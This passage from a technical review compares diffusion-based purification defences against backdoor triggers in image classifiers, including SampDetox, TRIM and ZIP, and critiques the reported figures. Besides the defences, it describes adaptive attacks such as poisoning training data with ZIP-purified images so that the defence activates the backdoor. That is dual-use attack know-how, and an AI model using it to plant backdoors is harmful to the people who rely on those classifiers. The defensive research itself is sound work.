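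The light pass matters only for some triggers. When May and colleagues removed it, the ASR for Invisible BadNet on CIFAR-100 rose from 20% to 84%, while TrojanNN stayed at 1%. The loss of clean accuracy also shrank, from 5 points to 1 with Invisible BadNet and from 9 to 4 with TrojanNN. Every user therefore loses four or five points of accuracy to protect against triggers that the saliency mask cannot isolate.

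Extending the light pass to step 150 cut the attack success rate for Invisible BadNet to 3% but raised the loss of clean accuracy from 5 points to 15. On the BadNet classifier, the loss rose from 18 points to 23. May and colleagues call this in line with other defences, but the three others they tested on that classifier lost between 7 and 15 points.

For BadNet on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50 and passes of 300 and 100 steps, the loss is 10 points in the main results but 18 in the appendix. The settings appear identical, and May and colleagues do not explain the difference. It could come from a different training run of the backdoored classifier. Whatever the cause, the 10-point figure may understate the loss.

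### SampDetox: light noise everywhere, then strong noise on what changed

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *SampDetox*, began by measuring how visible triggers are and how much noise they withstand. They applied each of ten attacks to 200 CIFAR-10 images. For a clean image x_c and its triggered copy x_p, they define the visibility of the trigger as

v = (1 − SSIM(x_c, x_p)) / 2

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window on brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 when they are identical. Each triggered image x_p was then mixed with noise ε, as (1 − η) · x_p + η · ε. The η at which the classifier's prediction changed was used as a measure of robustness.

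In Yang and colleagues' examples, a WaNet image scored 0.005 for visibility and 0.072 for robustness, and a BadNet image scored 0.045 and 0.075. SIG, an attack that adds wavy stripes to the whole image, scored 0.197 and 0.432. Across the full set, they found that triggers with a visibility below 0.13 had a robustness below 0.18. If this holds in general, triggers that are hard to see are easy to destroy, so any trigger that is hard to destroy should be easy to see.

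A defender cannot compute v, because they have no clean copy of the image. SampDetox uses a denoised copy in its place:

1. Add noise to the whole image up to step t1 = 20 and denoise it. This is meant to destroy faint triggers.
2. Compute the SSIM between the incoming image and the denoised copy in a small window around each pixel, which gives a map M.
3. Add noise to each pixel i of the denoised copy up to its own step, m_i = t2 · M_i, with t2 = 120.
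4. Denoise from step 120 down to 0, leaving each pixel alone until the step number falls below its m_i.

SampDetox never queries the classifier, so the defence works the same way whichever model the user is calling.

Step 3 cannot be right as written, because SSIM is highest where two images agree. The formula would put the most noise on the pixels that changed least, but Yang and colleagues say they want it on the pixels that changed most. The method makes sense if M measures dissimilarity, for example 1 − SSIM. A pixel whose window has an SSIM of 0.5 would then receive noise up to step 60.

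The step numbers are also not comparable with those of DiffPure or Sancdifi, because Yang and colleagues use a cosine schedule, which adds noise more slowly at the start. On the standard version of that schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.04 at step 20 and 0.20 at step 120, on the −1 to 1 scale, whereas the linear schedule reaches 0.32 by step 100. SampDetox's strong noise is therefore weaker than the lightest uniform noise that May and colleagues tried.

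The table shows CIFAR-10 results for five of the ten attacks, with a PreAct-ResNet18 classifier. "Light only" means Yang and colleagues stopped after step 1.

| Trigger | Visibility v | CA, no defence (%) | CA, full (%) | ASR, light only (%) | ASR, full (%) | PA, full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 0.052 | 92.00 | 89.57 | 6.61 | 2.11 | 90.15 |
| TrojanNN | 0.137 | 93.20 | 92.78 | 46.86 | 1.86 | 89.95 |
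| SIG | 0.185 | 84.94 | 83.71 | 92.33 | 11.03 | 65.06 |
| Blended | 0.067 | 93.85 | 90.23 | 1.86 | 1.96 | 86.65 |
| WaNet | 0.005 | 91.43 | 89.34 | 5.60 | 5.59 | 88.92 |

The local noise makes a large difference to SIG and TrojanNN and almost none to Blended and WaNet, which fits the design. SIG remains the hardest case, probably because its stripes run across the whole image and leave little untouched content to restore it from. Across all ten attacks, clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 3.6 points, mostly because of the denoising. With the same noise and no denoising, the ASR was similar, but clean accuracy dropped to 48–59%.

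The WaNet row also shows that very light noise was enough to counter an image warp on CIFAR-10. The tests of uniform noise had not shown whether a warp would need strong noise.

The BadNet row is harder to accept. The patch shifts its pixels by up to about 1, roughly 24 times the noise at step 20, so a denoiser should reproduce it almost exactly. In tests by May and colleagues, uniform noise at step 100 left 90% of BadNet attacks working, yet Yang and colleagues report only 6.61% with much less noise. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, tested a similar 20-step pass on its own, with the same classifier design and test set. It cut the ASR for WaNet from 90% to 1%, but BadNet stayed at 95%, the same as without a defence. For Blended they measured 53%, against 1.86% in the table.

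The published descriptions do not explain the gap. Yang and colleagues may have trained a classifier whose backdoor reacted only to very exact pixel values, which would fit the low robustness score of their BadNet images. An attacker could train a less fragile backdoor, so I would treat their BadNet result as a favourable case for the defence.

Yang and colleagues chose t1 and t2 by trying different values. Raising t1 from 5 to 20 lowered the average ASR of five faint attacks from 27.6% to 1.7%, and raising it further to 40 lowered clean accuracy by another eight points. For five conspicuous attacks, raising t2 from 40 to 120 lowered the ASR from 30.1% to 2.3%, and at 250 the PA had fallen from 85.2% to 77.0%. They tuned against the same attacks they report, which a zero-shot defender could not do. The sweeps also do not match the main results. At t2 = 120, average clean accuracy is 92.0%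 in the sweep, but the undefended classifiers for the same five attacks average 89.1% in the main results.

The justification for using the denoised copy as a reference is a theorem that trigger pixels change more on average than clean pixels when the image is noised and denoised. The proof assumes that the network predicts noise less accurately on a trigger than on ordinary content, because the trigger lies outside its training data. That assumption is close to the conclusion, and it is doubtful at low noise. A bright patch barely changes when the noise is a twenty-fourth of its strength, while fur, grass and other fine texture can change noticeably. The map could then highlight the texture instead of the patch.

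Results on DTD, a set of texture photographs whose classes depend on fine detail, point to the same problem. SampDetox lowered clean accuracy from 65.4% to 57.5% in the BadNet test, though this was still the smallest loss among the seven defences that Yang and colleagues compared.

### TRIM: replacing regions that change the answer

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, test directly whether a region affects the classifier's answer. Their method, TRIM, has five steps:

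1. Split the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines objects and their parts. Drop very small regions and merge those that overlap heavily.
2. Set aside every region that covers more than 25% of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background.
3. Replace each remaining region, one at a time, with new content, and leave the rest of the image as it was.
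4. Send each altered copy to the suspect classifier. Flag the region if the answer differs from the answer for the original image.
5. Combine all flagged regions into one mask, fill that mask once in the original image, and classify the result.

For high-resolution images, TRIM generates the new content with a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, that fills a masked area to match its surroundings. This is the extreme case of local noising, because the replacement does not use the region's old content at all, whereas Sancdifi and SampDetox leave a faded version of the trigger under the noise. For low-resolution images, TRIM uses an older algorithm by Telea that spreads the colours of neighbouring pixels inwards. The CIFAR-10 results therefore do not use a diffusion model, and only the high-resolution tests show what one contributes.

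TRIM also stores each verdict, harmless or suspicious, with a list of numbers that a small separate network computes from the region. When a later region's list is similar enough to a stored one, TRIM reuses the old verdict and skips the test. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and the default threshold is 0.9.

On CIFAR-10, the average ASR over five attacks fell from 97.94% to 3.77%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the average ASR fell from 78.45% to 5.06%, and clean accuracy fell from 81.58% to 76.81%. The initial average ASR on ImageNet-10 is misleadingly low because one of the five attacks failed even without the defense, with an ASR of 10.46%, about chance level for ten classes. Without that attack, the average ASR fell from about 95% to 5%.

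Unlike a method based on denoising, TRIM does not need a trigger to look unnatural. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested it against VSSC, an attack whose triggers fit naturally into the scene, and the attack success rate on ImageNet-10 fell from 91.61% to 5.13%. TRIM was less effective against triggers that the attacker computes separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, 16.34% of those attacks still worked, compared with 98.12% without the defence.

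Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an ASR of about 6% for TRIM against Blended on both test sets, but this may not show that TRIM removes image-wide triggers. Replacing a region or two would leave most of an image-wide pattern in place, and they describe the triggers in that comparison as 3×3 pixels, so their Blended trigger may have been a semi-transparent patch. They did not test WaNet.

Removing a region can change the classifier's answer even if the region held no trigger. This can happen with the wheels in a picture of a car, for example, so TRIM excludes large regions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this safeguard on ImageNet-10 images with a 24×24 patch. When they loosened the setting that limits which regions TRIM examines, from 0.15 to 0.5, TRIM removed more of the image and clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 38.2%. The ASR rose from 3.6% to 12.1%, probably because the classifier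 was guessing on badly damaged pictures, and with ten classes about a tenth of guesses land on the target label.

If TRIM wrongly flags a patch of grass once, it can reuse that stored verdict to remove similar grass from later images without another test. Loosening the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 in the same series of tests lowered clean accuracy from 73.1% to 24.9%.

The reported running times are hard to reconcile. One Stable Diffusion replacement takes 5.87 seconds, and an ImageNet-10 image has about 52 regions to test, so replacing them all would take about five minutes. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report around 7 seconds of replacement time per image. Stored verdicts do not fully explain the difference, because 28% of regions still needed a replacement after 1,000 images, which would take about 85 seconds per image.

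Testing regions one at a time can also miss duplicate triggers. If an attacker puts the same patch in two corners and either copy is enough to trigger the backdoor, removing one doesn't change the answer, so TRIM flags neither. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that triggers can escape detection if removing them singly has no effect on the answer. In their own test with two triggers on CIFAR-10, the ASR was only 3.45%, but in the two-trigger examples they illustrate, the patches target different labels and one dominates, so removing the dominant one does change the answer.

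### When the mask is wrong

All three methods depend on the mask, and it can fail by missing the trigger or by covering the object.

Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that SampDetox misses small patches because it measures a trigger's visibility over the whole image. BadNet's 3×3 square hardly changes the overall SSIM, so SampDetox treats it as a faint trigger, even though removing it takes strong noise. In their tests, the local noise often landed in the wrong place, and 73% of TrojanNN attacks on CIFAR-10 still worked, compared with 1.86% in the table above.

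Their own defence trains one network to find patches, using clean images with random synthetic triggers pasted on, and uses another to fill in the areas the first one marks. These two networks alone cut the ASR for BadNet on CIFAR-10 to 0.92%, with a PA of 90.67%, so locating a patch accurately can be enough without a diffusion model. They did not help against Blended, where the ASR stayed at 99.43%. The defender also needs a small set of clean images similar to the task's, so the method is no longer zero-shot.

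Li, Zhu and colleagues also found that running a light diffusion pass before looking for the patch raised the ASR for BadNet from 2.38% to at least 25%. They attribute this to the diffusion model smoothing the sharp edges that reveal a patch. SampDetox also runs a light pass first, but it looks for the trigger by comparing the image before and after that pass. The loss of edges could therefore help it in principle, but only if the patch changes more than its surroundings.

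Sancdifi's more common error is covering the object, because its mask marks the top 5% of pixels in every image, whether or not it contains a trigger. In a clean photograph, those pixels are the body of a frog or the petals of a flower, so the method adds its strongest noise to the part of the picture the classifier relies on most.

When Yang and colleagues ran Sancdifi as a comparison on CIFAR-10 with BadNet, the classifier correctly labelled 89.55% of triggered images but only 76.59% of clean ones, probably because much of the mask covers the trigger when there is one, which leaves more of the object intact. Clean accuracy fell by 15 points, compared with the 2 points that May and colleagues report for the same attack with a different classifier. Against WaNet, whose trigger spreads across the whole image, the noise had no small region to target, and the classifier correctly labelled 42.97%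 of triggered images.

SampDetox avoids most of this damage because an ordinary image should change little in the light pass and so receive little strong noise. For the same reason, it works less well on triggers that the diffusion model treats as normal content. Yang and colleagues tested a composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of two ordinary images. SampDetox lowered the attack's ASR only from 90.17% to 37.28%, and PA was 38.45%. They expect the same weakness when the triggers are everyday physical objects.

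They also tested attackers who know about the defence, but these attackers only added noise during training to make the trigger tougher. This mostly destroyed the WaNet attack, whose ASR at the highest noise setting was 1.36% even without a defence. Against the toughened BadNet, SampDetox kept the ASR below 2.4%. Neither attacker tried to make the map inaccurate, for example with a smooth, plain-coloured trigger that comes through the light pass unchanged.

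An attacker can also place the trigger on top of the object. The purple sunglasses that Chen and colleagues used against a face-recognition system cover the eyes. Even if a mask marks the sunglasses exactly, the diffusion model has to redraw the eyes with no information about whose they were. The classifier might then stop identifying the face as the attacker's chosen person but still fail to recognise the right one.

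## Blurring first and restoring afterwards: ZIP

A mask helps only when the trigger sits in one area and the defender can find it. Zero-shot image purification (ZIP), the method of Shi and colleagues, needs no mask. It blurs the whole image, then a diffusion model starts from pure noise and generates a new image that must match the original when both are blurred.

The diffusion model therefore receives only what the blur leaves of the trigger, which is less than in DiffPure, where the whole trigger goes in, faded and covered with noise. ZIP's reverse process always starts from pure noise, so the defender chooses the strength of the blur instead of a noise level t*.

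### What a blur keeps and what it removes

The blur is average pooling. It cuts the image into blocks of n×n pixels and replaces each block with its average, separately for each colour channel. Let A stand for this operation and A† (its pseudo-inverse) for the operation that copies each average back to every pixel of its block. A†Ax is then the image at full size with every block flat. Any image splits exactly into two parts:

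x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

I is the identity operation, which leaves an image unchanged. The term A†Ax is the part of the image that the blur keeps, and the other term is the difference between each pixel and its block's average, which the blur removes.

Here is one 2×2 block in one colour channel, on the −1 to 1 scale. The trigger adds 1 to the top-left pixel.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
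|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean block | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Part the blur keeps | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Part the blur removes | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| Block with trigger | +0.20 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Part the blur keeps, with trigger | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The trigger has raised the kept part by 0.25 on all four pixels. If the diffusion model then recreates the missing detail of the clean block perfectly, the output is −0.55, −0.35, 0.05 and 0.25, which is the clean block with 0.25 added to every pixel. The bright dot has become a faint, even brightening.

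The blur removes only the trigger's variation within a block, so a trigger that adds 1 to all four pixels of a 2×2 block survives intact. Independent random values largely cancel, and averaging them over an n×n block makes them n times smaller. In the Blended attack with a random pattern at 20% strength, the pattern shifts a typical pixel by about 15 of the 255 brightness levels. After pooling over 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 blocks, about 7, 4 and 2 levels remain.

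Blending also reduces the original image's contrast by a fifth, since the triggered image is 0.8x + 0.2k. Pooling does little to remove this change because it is as smooth as the image itself.

The model has to generate more when the blocks are larger. Blur 2 (2×2 blocks) keeps a quarter of the numbers in an image, blur 4 a sixteenth and blur 8 a sixty-fourth. Blur 4 reduces a 256×256 photograph to a 64×64 thumbnail, in which most objects are still easy to recognise, but it reduces a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image to 8×8 pixels.

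### Holding the generated picture to the blurred one

The technique for restoring the image comes from Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*. They wanted to enlarge small photographs, colour black-and-white ones and fill in missing areas with a single pretrained diffusion model and no further training. Their method, DDNM, changes one thing in the reverse process. At each step it leaves the fine detail of the network's estimate x̂_0 alone and overwrites the rest with the degraded input y:

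x̃_0 = A†y + (I − A†A) x̂_0

Blurring x̃_0 gives exactly y, whatever the network predicted. The sampler then adds noise to x̃_0 and moves to the next, less noisy step. In the early steps, the imposed averages and the generated detail may not match, for instance when their edges don't line up. The added noise covers the mismatch, and the network makes its next prediction from an image that already contains the right averages.

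Shi and colleagues apply this to a triggered image x + p, where p is everything the trigger changed. The definition is broad enough to include a warp, because p can be the difference between the warped and the clean image. The defender blurs the input to get y = A(x + p). The fast version of ZIP then works as follows:

1. Start from an image of pure noise.
2. Run the network to predict the noise, and compute the estimate x̂_0.
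3. Overwrite the kept part of x̂_0 with A†y to get x̃_0.
4. Mix x̃_0 with the uncorrected x̂_0, giving x̂_0 more weight as the noise falls.
5. Add noise back up to the level of 50 steps earlier, and return to step 2 until no noise is left.

They write the correction for the noisy image x_t, not for the estimate:

x̂_t = √ā_t · A†y + (I − A†A) x_t + √(1 − ā_t) · A†A ε̂

Subtracting the predicted noise √(1 − ā_t) · ε̂ and dividing by √ā_t turns this into the formula for x̃_0, so the two forms agree. So without the mixing in step 4, the fast version of ZIP with one blur is DDNM applied to a triggered image.

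The result is a plausible image consistent with the blurred one, though other images may be too. Yu and colleagues object that ZIP can still alter fine visual details. This follows from the method, because the diffusion model generates all detail smaller than a block.

### The trigger term that ZIP leaves out

The formula above has a known error. If the finished picture is to be the clean image x, the defender should impose the average of x, but y is the average of x + p. The correct version subtracts the difference:

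x̃_0 = A†y − A†Ap + (I − A†A) x̂_0

A zero-shot defender does not know p, so it cannot compute A†Ap. Shi and colleagues drop the term and give three reasons why this does little harm.

The ZIP paper argues that the trigger term is tiny early on because, in the noisy form, it is multiplied by √ā_t, which is about 0.006 at step 1,000 of the standard linear schedule. But the same factor multiplies A†y, so the trigger's strength relative to the picture never changes, and the factor rises to 1 by the last step.

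The ZIP paper also argues that attackers use faint patterns to avoid notice. This is true of Blended, but a BadNet patch can use the full brightness range.

The remaining argument is that triggers consist mostly of abrupt changes from pixel to pixel, which pooling removes. It relies on *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021), which compared the spatial frequencies of clean images with those of images carrying eight kinds of trigger. Every trigger added strong high frequencies, and a detector trained to detect them caught 98.5% of triggered images on average.

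A trigger can have both strong high frequencies and strong low ones. A plain white square has sharp edges, which produce high frequencies, but pooling leaves solid white wherever a pooling block lies entirely inside the square. Shi and colleagues tested only triggers with random patterns, on which averaging works best.

Zeng and colleagues also showed that an attacker can avoid high frequencies. Smoothing an existing trigger weakened the attack too much, so they computed new triggers that were smooth from the start, and these worked well. Blurring an image removes little of a smooth trigger.

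*Lite-BD* (2026), a later defence paper, reports results for ZIP that fit this. On CIFAR-10, 92% of attacks using SIG's smooth stripes still worked against ZIP, as did every BadNet attack. A patch of plain colour or a weak blur could explain the BadNet result.

### What the error bound covers

An approximation repeated at every step could build up. To rule this out, Shi and colleagues compare the actual run with an ideal run in which the defender knows the trigger. They expect the two noisy images to differ by the blurred trigger, √ā_t · A†Ap, and define δ_t as any further difference that is still visible after pooling. Their theorem states

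‖δ_t‖ ≤ (1 − ā_t) · √α_{t+1} / √(1 − ā_{t+1}) · ‖A‖ · ‖ε′_{t+1}‖

Here ε′ is how much adding the blurred trigger to the network's input changes its noise prediction. The fraction in front is close to √(1 − ā_t), so it is below 1 and falls to zero at the end. For n×n pooling, ‖A‖ is 1/n. The error from each step therefore stays small if ε′ is small.

Their corollary describes the finished image:

output = x_0 + A†Ap + δ′_0, with Aδ′_0 = 0

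where x_0 is the ideal purified image and δ′_0 is a difference in fine detail that pooling cannot register. The output still contains the blurred trigger, like the extra 0.25 in the worked block. A shorter argument leads to the same place. Every corrected estimate has exactly the averages in y, including the last one, and y contains the trigger's averages.

The theorem's bound is tightest when ε′ is small, but a small ε′ means that the network's noise prediction hardly changes when the blurred trigger is present, so what remains of the trigger stays in the image. To remove it, the network would have to count it as noise, which means changing its prediction by √ā_t · A†Ap / √(1 − ā_t). The theorem also places no limit on δ′_0, so it does not rule out that the model generates fine detail that suits the trigger.

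Wang and colleagues reported the same problem with noise, writing that DDNM "fully inherits the noise contained in" y. When they enlarged small, noisy portraits sixteenfold, DDNM's output scored 13.1 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the original, where higher is better. DDNM+, a version with a looser constraint, scored 19.4.

### Easing off the constraint near the end

ZIP's answer is to let the network gradually take over. Shi and colleagues call the weight a confidence score. In terms of the estimate, it gives

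x̃_0 = x̂_0 + (1 − ā_t^λ) · A†(y − A x̂_0)

The last factor is the gap between the blurred input and the blurred estimate. The correction closes a share 1 − ā_t^λ of that gap and leaves the remaining share, ā_t^λ, as the network predicted it. With λ = 0, the input has no influence. As λ goes to infinity, the method approaches DDNM. The table gives the network's share, ā_t^λ, at several points, with step numbers for the standard linear schedule.

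| Step | ā | Network's share, λ = 2 | Network's share, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

With λ = 2, the network's share passes one half at about step 180, and with λ = 10, at about step 80. By then the picture's layout and main colours have settled, and the network mostly cleans up the existing image. The end of a ZIP run therefore resembles DiffPure with light noise, except that the trigger has lost its fine detail before this stage begins.

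The blur reduces a random Blended pattern to a grid of faint, flat squares, far weaker than the noise at step 200. DiffPure removes such faint disturbances well, and the last steps of ZIP can remove this one for the same reason. Step 50 is the last step where the correction has any real effect. If the network clears the grid completely from its own estimate there, the correction puts back 6% of it with λ = 2 and 26% with λ = 10, while DDNM puts back all of it.

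The formula has the same structure as the one in DDNM+, which also shrinks the correction in the late steps. Wang and colleagues calculate the amount of shrinkage from the strength of the noise in y, and the user supplies this strength. The defender has no such number for an unknown trigger, so λ is a guess about how strong the trigger's remains will be.

### Averaging a blur and a greyscale conversion

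ZIP can use several transformations at once. Besides blurring, Shi and colleagues use greyscale conversion, where A averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel and A† copies the average to all three. This removes colour but keeps brightness at full sharpness. They compute a corrected image for each transformation and average the results, aiming to destroy an unknown trigger more thoroughly.

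The mean has a different effect. Pooling and greyscale conversion act on separate properties of the image, so each part of the image falls into one of four groups.

| Part of the picture | Blur alone | Greyscale alone | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse brightness | fixed by input | fixed by input | fixed by input |
| Coarse colour | fixed by input | generated | pulled halfway to input |
| Fine brightness detail | generated | fixed by input | pulled halfway to input |
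| Fine colour detail | generated | generated | generated |

Adding greyscale to a blur therefore constrains coarse colour less tightly, but it also brings back fine brightness detail, including the trigger's. For example, greyscale conversion preserves a white dot on a dark background that a blur would remove. Applying the two in sequence would destroy more, keeping only coarse brightness. Wang and colleagues describe how to chain operations in this way and use it to restore old photographs.

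Shi and colleagues use the mean only on CIFAR-10, and a blur alone on the other two test sets. The mean probably improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 because a 32×32 picture keeps little detail after pooling, and the sharp brightness from the greyscale copy helps the model redraw the object.

### Results on three test sets

Shi and colleagues trained backdoored ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, and purified the test images with a public diffusion model from OpenAI. In the table, "Blur" means the classifier received the blurred image with no restoration.

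| Test set | Attack | CA, no defence (%) | CA, blur (%) | CA, ZIP (%) | ASR, blur (%) | ASR, ZIP (%) | PA, ZIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNet | 82.31 | 58.19 | 78.97 | 21.78 | 5.53 | 79.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 80.26 | 55.91 | 72.62 | 3.04 | 7.75 | 57.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | PhysicalBA | 85.30 | 41.84 | 80.10 | 1.09 | 4.33 | 80.33 |
| GTSRB | BadNet | 96.53 | 95.98 | 96.18 | 7.33 | 6.19 | 96.03 |
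| GTSRB | Blended | 96.58 | 93.68 | 95.74 | 11.07 | 8.53 | 81.27 |
| GTSRB | PhysicalBA | 96.83 | 91.00 | 95.44 | 5.53 | 6.57 | 94.91 |
| Imagenette | BadNet | 84.99 | 81.47 | 84.05 | 16.45 | 7.55 | 83.97 |
| Imagenette | Blended | 86.14 | 78.95 | 81.42 | 79.41 | 8.35 | 78.36 |
| Imagenette | PhysicalBA | 90.67 | 84.84 | 87.26 | 32.40 | 10.91 | 86.54 |

ZIP's attack success rates (ASR) appear to include images that truly belong to the target class, so they overstate how often the backdoor still works. Against BadNet on GTSRB, ZIP has an ASR of 6.19% and a PA of 96.03%. If the ASR left out the target class, at least 5.8% of all triggered images would have a wrong label, and PA could not exceed 94.2%. The target class makes up 5.70% of that test set, so only about half a point of the 6.19% comes from the backdoor. On Imagenette, with ten classes and an accuracy of about 84%, a perfect defence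 would have an ASR of roughly 8%, and ZIP's is between 7.6% and 10.9%.

The CIFAR-10 figures are harder to interpret. If the same rule applies there, an ASR of 4.33% means that the classifier recognised fewer than half of the true target-class images, although it classified 80% of all images correctly. Shi and colleagues do not discuss this, and they may have counted differently on this dataset.

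On CIFAR-10, the restoration mainly recovers accuracy, with gains of 17 to 38 points over the blurred image. On GTSRB it adds little, because a traffic sign's shape and colours survive a blur and the blur alone stops most attacks.

On Imagenette, the diffusion stage raises clean accuracy by only about 2.5 points, but it cuts the ASR for Blended from 79% to 8%. Most of the removal of Blended triggers on large images therefore happens in this stage, although Shi and colleagues describe the blur as destroying the trigger and the diffusion model as repairing the picture.

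Accuracy on triggered images is also worst for Blended. After ZIP, the classifier labels 73% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 58% of triggered ones. On GTSRB the figures are 96% and 81%. Few of the misclassified triggered images are given the target label. One likely cause of the errors is the lost contrast, which blurring doesn't fix and the network may leave uncorrected because many ordinary photographs look washed out.

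### Comparison with DDNM and with blurring before DiffPure

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues compare ZIP on Imagenette with the two methods it borrows from, using the same blur, number of steps and noise schedule for all three.

| Attack | Method | CA (%) | ASR (%) | PA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Blur, then DiffPure | 75.13 | 10.16 | 74.31 |
| BadNet | Blur, then DDNM | 84.56 | 9.14 | 82.24 |
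| BadNet | ZIP | 84.05 | 7.55 | 83.97 |
| Blended | Blur, then DiffPure | 75.89 | 13.53 | 73.98 |
| Blended | Blur, then DDNM | 85.37 | 93.37 | 15.46 |
| Blended | ZIP | 81.42 | 8.35 | 78.36 |

Blurring before DiffPure stops most attacks but lowers clean accuracy by about ten points. DiffPure does not require its output to match the input. If the noise is light, the network's input is still clearly a blurred photograph, and its output mostly is too. If the noise is heavy, the network can add sharp detail but may also change the object.

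The DDNM rows are close to a direct test of the weight ā^λ, since DDNM and ZIP otherwise perform the same correction. The weight hardly matters against BadNet, but against Blended the ASR is 93.37% without it and 8.35% with it. DDNM does worse there than the blurred image alone, which has an ASR of 79%. Shi and colleagues explain that DDNM restores the attack pattern during diffusion. Its output has to reproduce the pattern's averages exactly, and the classifier may respond to these more readily in a sharp picture than in a blurred one, because sharp pictures are closer to its training images.

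The weight lowers accuracy somewhat. On the Blended classifier, clean accuracy is four points lower with ZIP than with DDNM, because the network also alters genuine content once the constraint loosens.

### How far the settings depend on the attack

Shi and colleagues describe ZIP as zero-shot. The purification procedure requires no knowledge of the attack, but they used such knowledge to choose its settings. They tested four transformations on Imagenette. Each cell below gives CA / ASR / PA in percent.

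| Transformation | BadNet | Blended | PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur 2 | 84.05 / 7.55 / 83.97 | 84.05 / 26.11 / 63.46 | 90.24 / 22.88 / 79.89 |
| Blur 4 | 82.77 / 7.15 / 82.39 | 81.42 / 8.35 / 78.36 | 87.26 / 10.91 / 86.54 |
| Blur 8 | 72.38 / 13.41 / 72.50 | 71.03 / 7.69 / 67.13 | 76.58 / 19.43 / 76.43 |
| Greyscale | 70.52 / 10.79 / 68.61 | 79.79 / 99.40 / 10.59 | 76.66 / 17.51 / 74.87 |

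The main results for Imagenette use blur 2 for BadNet and blur 4 for Blended and PhysicalBA. A defender who doesn't know the attack cannot choose the blur this way. Using blur 2 for all three attacks would leave the ASR at 26% for Blended and 23% for PhysicalBA.

Using blur 4 for everything works nearly as well as the published mixture. The ASR is between 7% and 11%, close to the minimum under the apparent counting rule, and clean accuracy is two to five points lower than with no defence. These results support the zero-shot claim on this test set as far as blur strength is concerned. A defender would still need a reason to choose 4 before seeing any results, and the right value probably depends on the size of the images and of the objects in them.

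Shi and colleagues conclude that stronger transformations generally lower the ASR, but only the Blended column supports this. For the two patch attacks, the ASR rises again at blur 8, where clean accuracy is 13 to 14 points below the undefended level and some of the additional misclassified images are assigned the target label. Wang and colleagues found that DDNM produces less realistic pictures when the pooling blocks are large, because each average guides only its own small area and the parts of the picture do not fit together. Their remedy, which ZIP does not use, lengthens the process by returning to a noisier step several times and denoising again.

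The greyscale row is consistent with the algebra. A greyscale copy keeps every spatial detail of a Blended pattern, and the attack succeeds 99.40% of the time.

The other setting, λ, is a more serious exception to the zero-shot claim. Shi and colleagues set it to 2 for Blended and 10 for the two patch attacks. They give no results for Blended at λ = 10 or the patch attacks at λ = 2, so the effect of a wrong choice is unknown. The DDNM comparison suggests that the harm could be large for Blended, because at λ = 10 the constraint stays close to DDNM's until about step 100. Using λ = 2 for every attack looks safer, with a loss of a few points of clean accuracy, but nobody has published that test on patch triggers.

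The ZIP paper says λ was chosen to score well on measures of fidelity, such as the one Wang and colleagues used. Measuring fidelity requires a reference image, and a zero-shot defender has only the incoming one. If that image contains a trigger, settings that preserve the trigger score better.

In the BDFirewall paper, Li and colleagues attribute ZIP's failures to treating every trigger the same way. This is consistent with the settings above, since Shi and colleagues got their best results by treating faint image-wide triggers and bright patches differently.

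### An attacker who trains on purified images

ZIP relies on public tools, so an attacker can run it too. Shi and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defence and poisons the training data with triggered images already purified with ZIP. The classifier then learns to link the target label to the purified trigger. At test time the attacker uses the original trigger, and the defender's purification turns it into the form the classifier learned.

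The attacker's images went through ZIP with blur and greyscale together. The table gives CA / ASR in percent for several choices by the defender.

| Defence at test time | BadNet | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.36 / 24.00 | 85.42 / 21.83 |
| ZIP, blur and greyscale (same as attacker) | 58.01 / 79.89 | 75.79 / 75.21 |
| ZIP, blur only | 82.39 / 18.47 | 81.63 / 28.83 |
| ZIP, greyscale only | 63.26 / 73.52 | 73.80 / 40.71 |

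When the defender used the same transformations as the attacker, the defence activated the backdoor. The success rate of BadNet attacks rose from about 24% on the unprotected classifier to 80% with ZIP in front of it.

Clean accuracy also fell, by 24 points for BadNet and 10 for Blended, so a defender in this position would be better off without ZIP. The drop probably occurred because every poisoned training image showed the slight marks that purification leaves, and the classifier learned to associate those marks with the target label. Ordinary images acquire the same marks when the defender purifies them.

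Shi and colleagues reply that the attacker may not know which transformation the defender uses, so defenders should vary it. Their results support this when the defender switches to blur alone, which returns the ASR to roughly its level without any defence. They also list greyscale alone as an effective switch, but in their test 74% of BadNet attacks and 41% of Blended attacks still worked. Greyscale may not differ enough from what the attacker used, because it was one of the attacker's two transformations and it keeps the trigger's shape.

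Varying the transformation is also limited by how few transformations work well. Of the four tested on Imagenette, only blur 4 kept the ASR near its minimum for all three attacks without a large loss of accuracy. Picking at random among blur 2, blur 4 and greyscale makes the defender harder to predict, but two of those three choices let a Blended attack succeed on at least a quarter of the images.

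## Guiding the restoration with a description of the image: SemPurify

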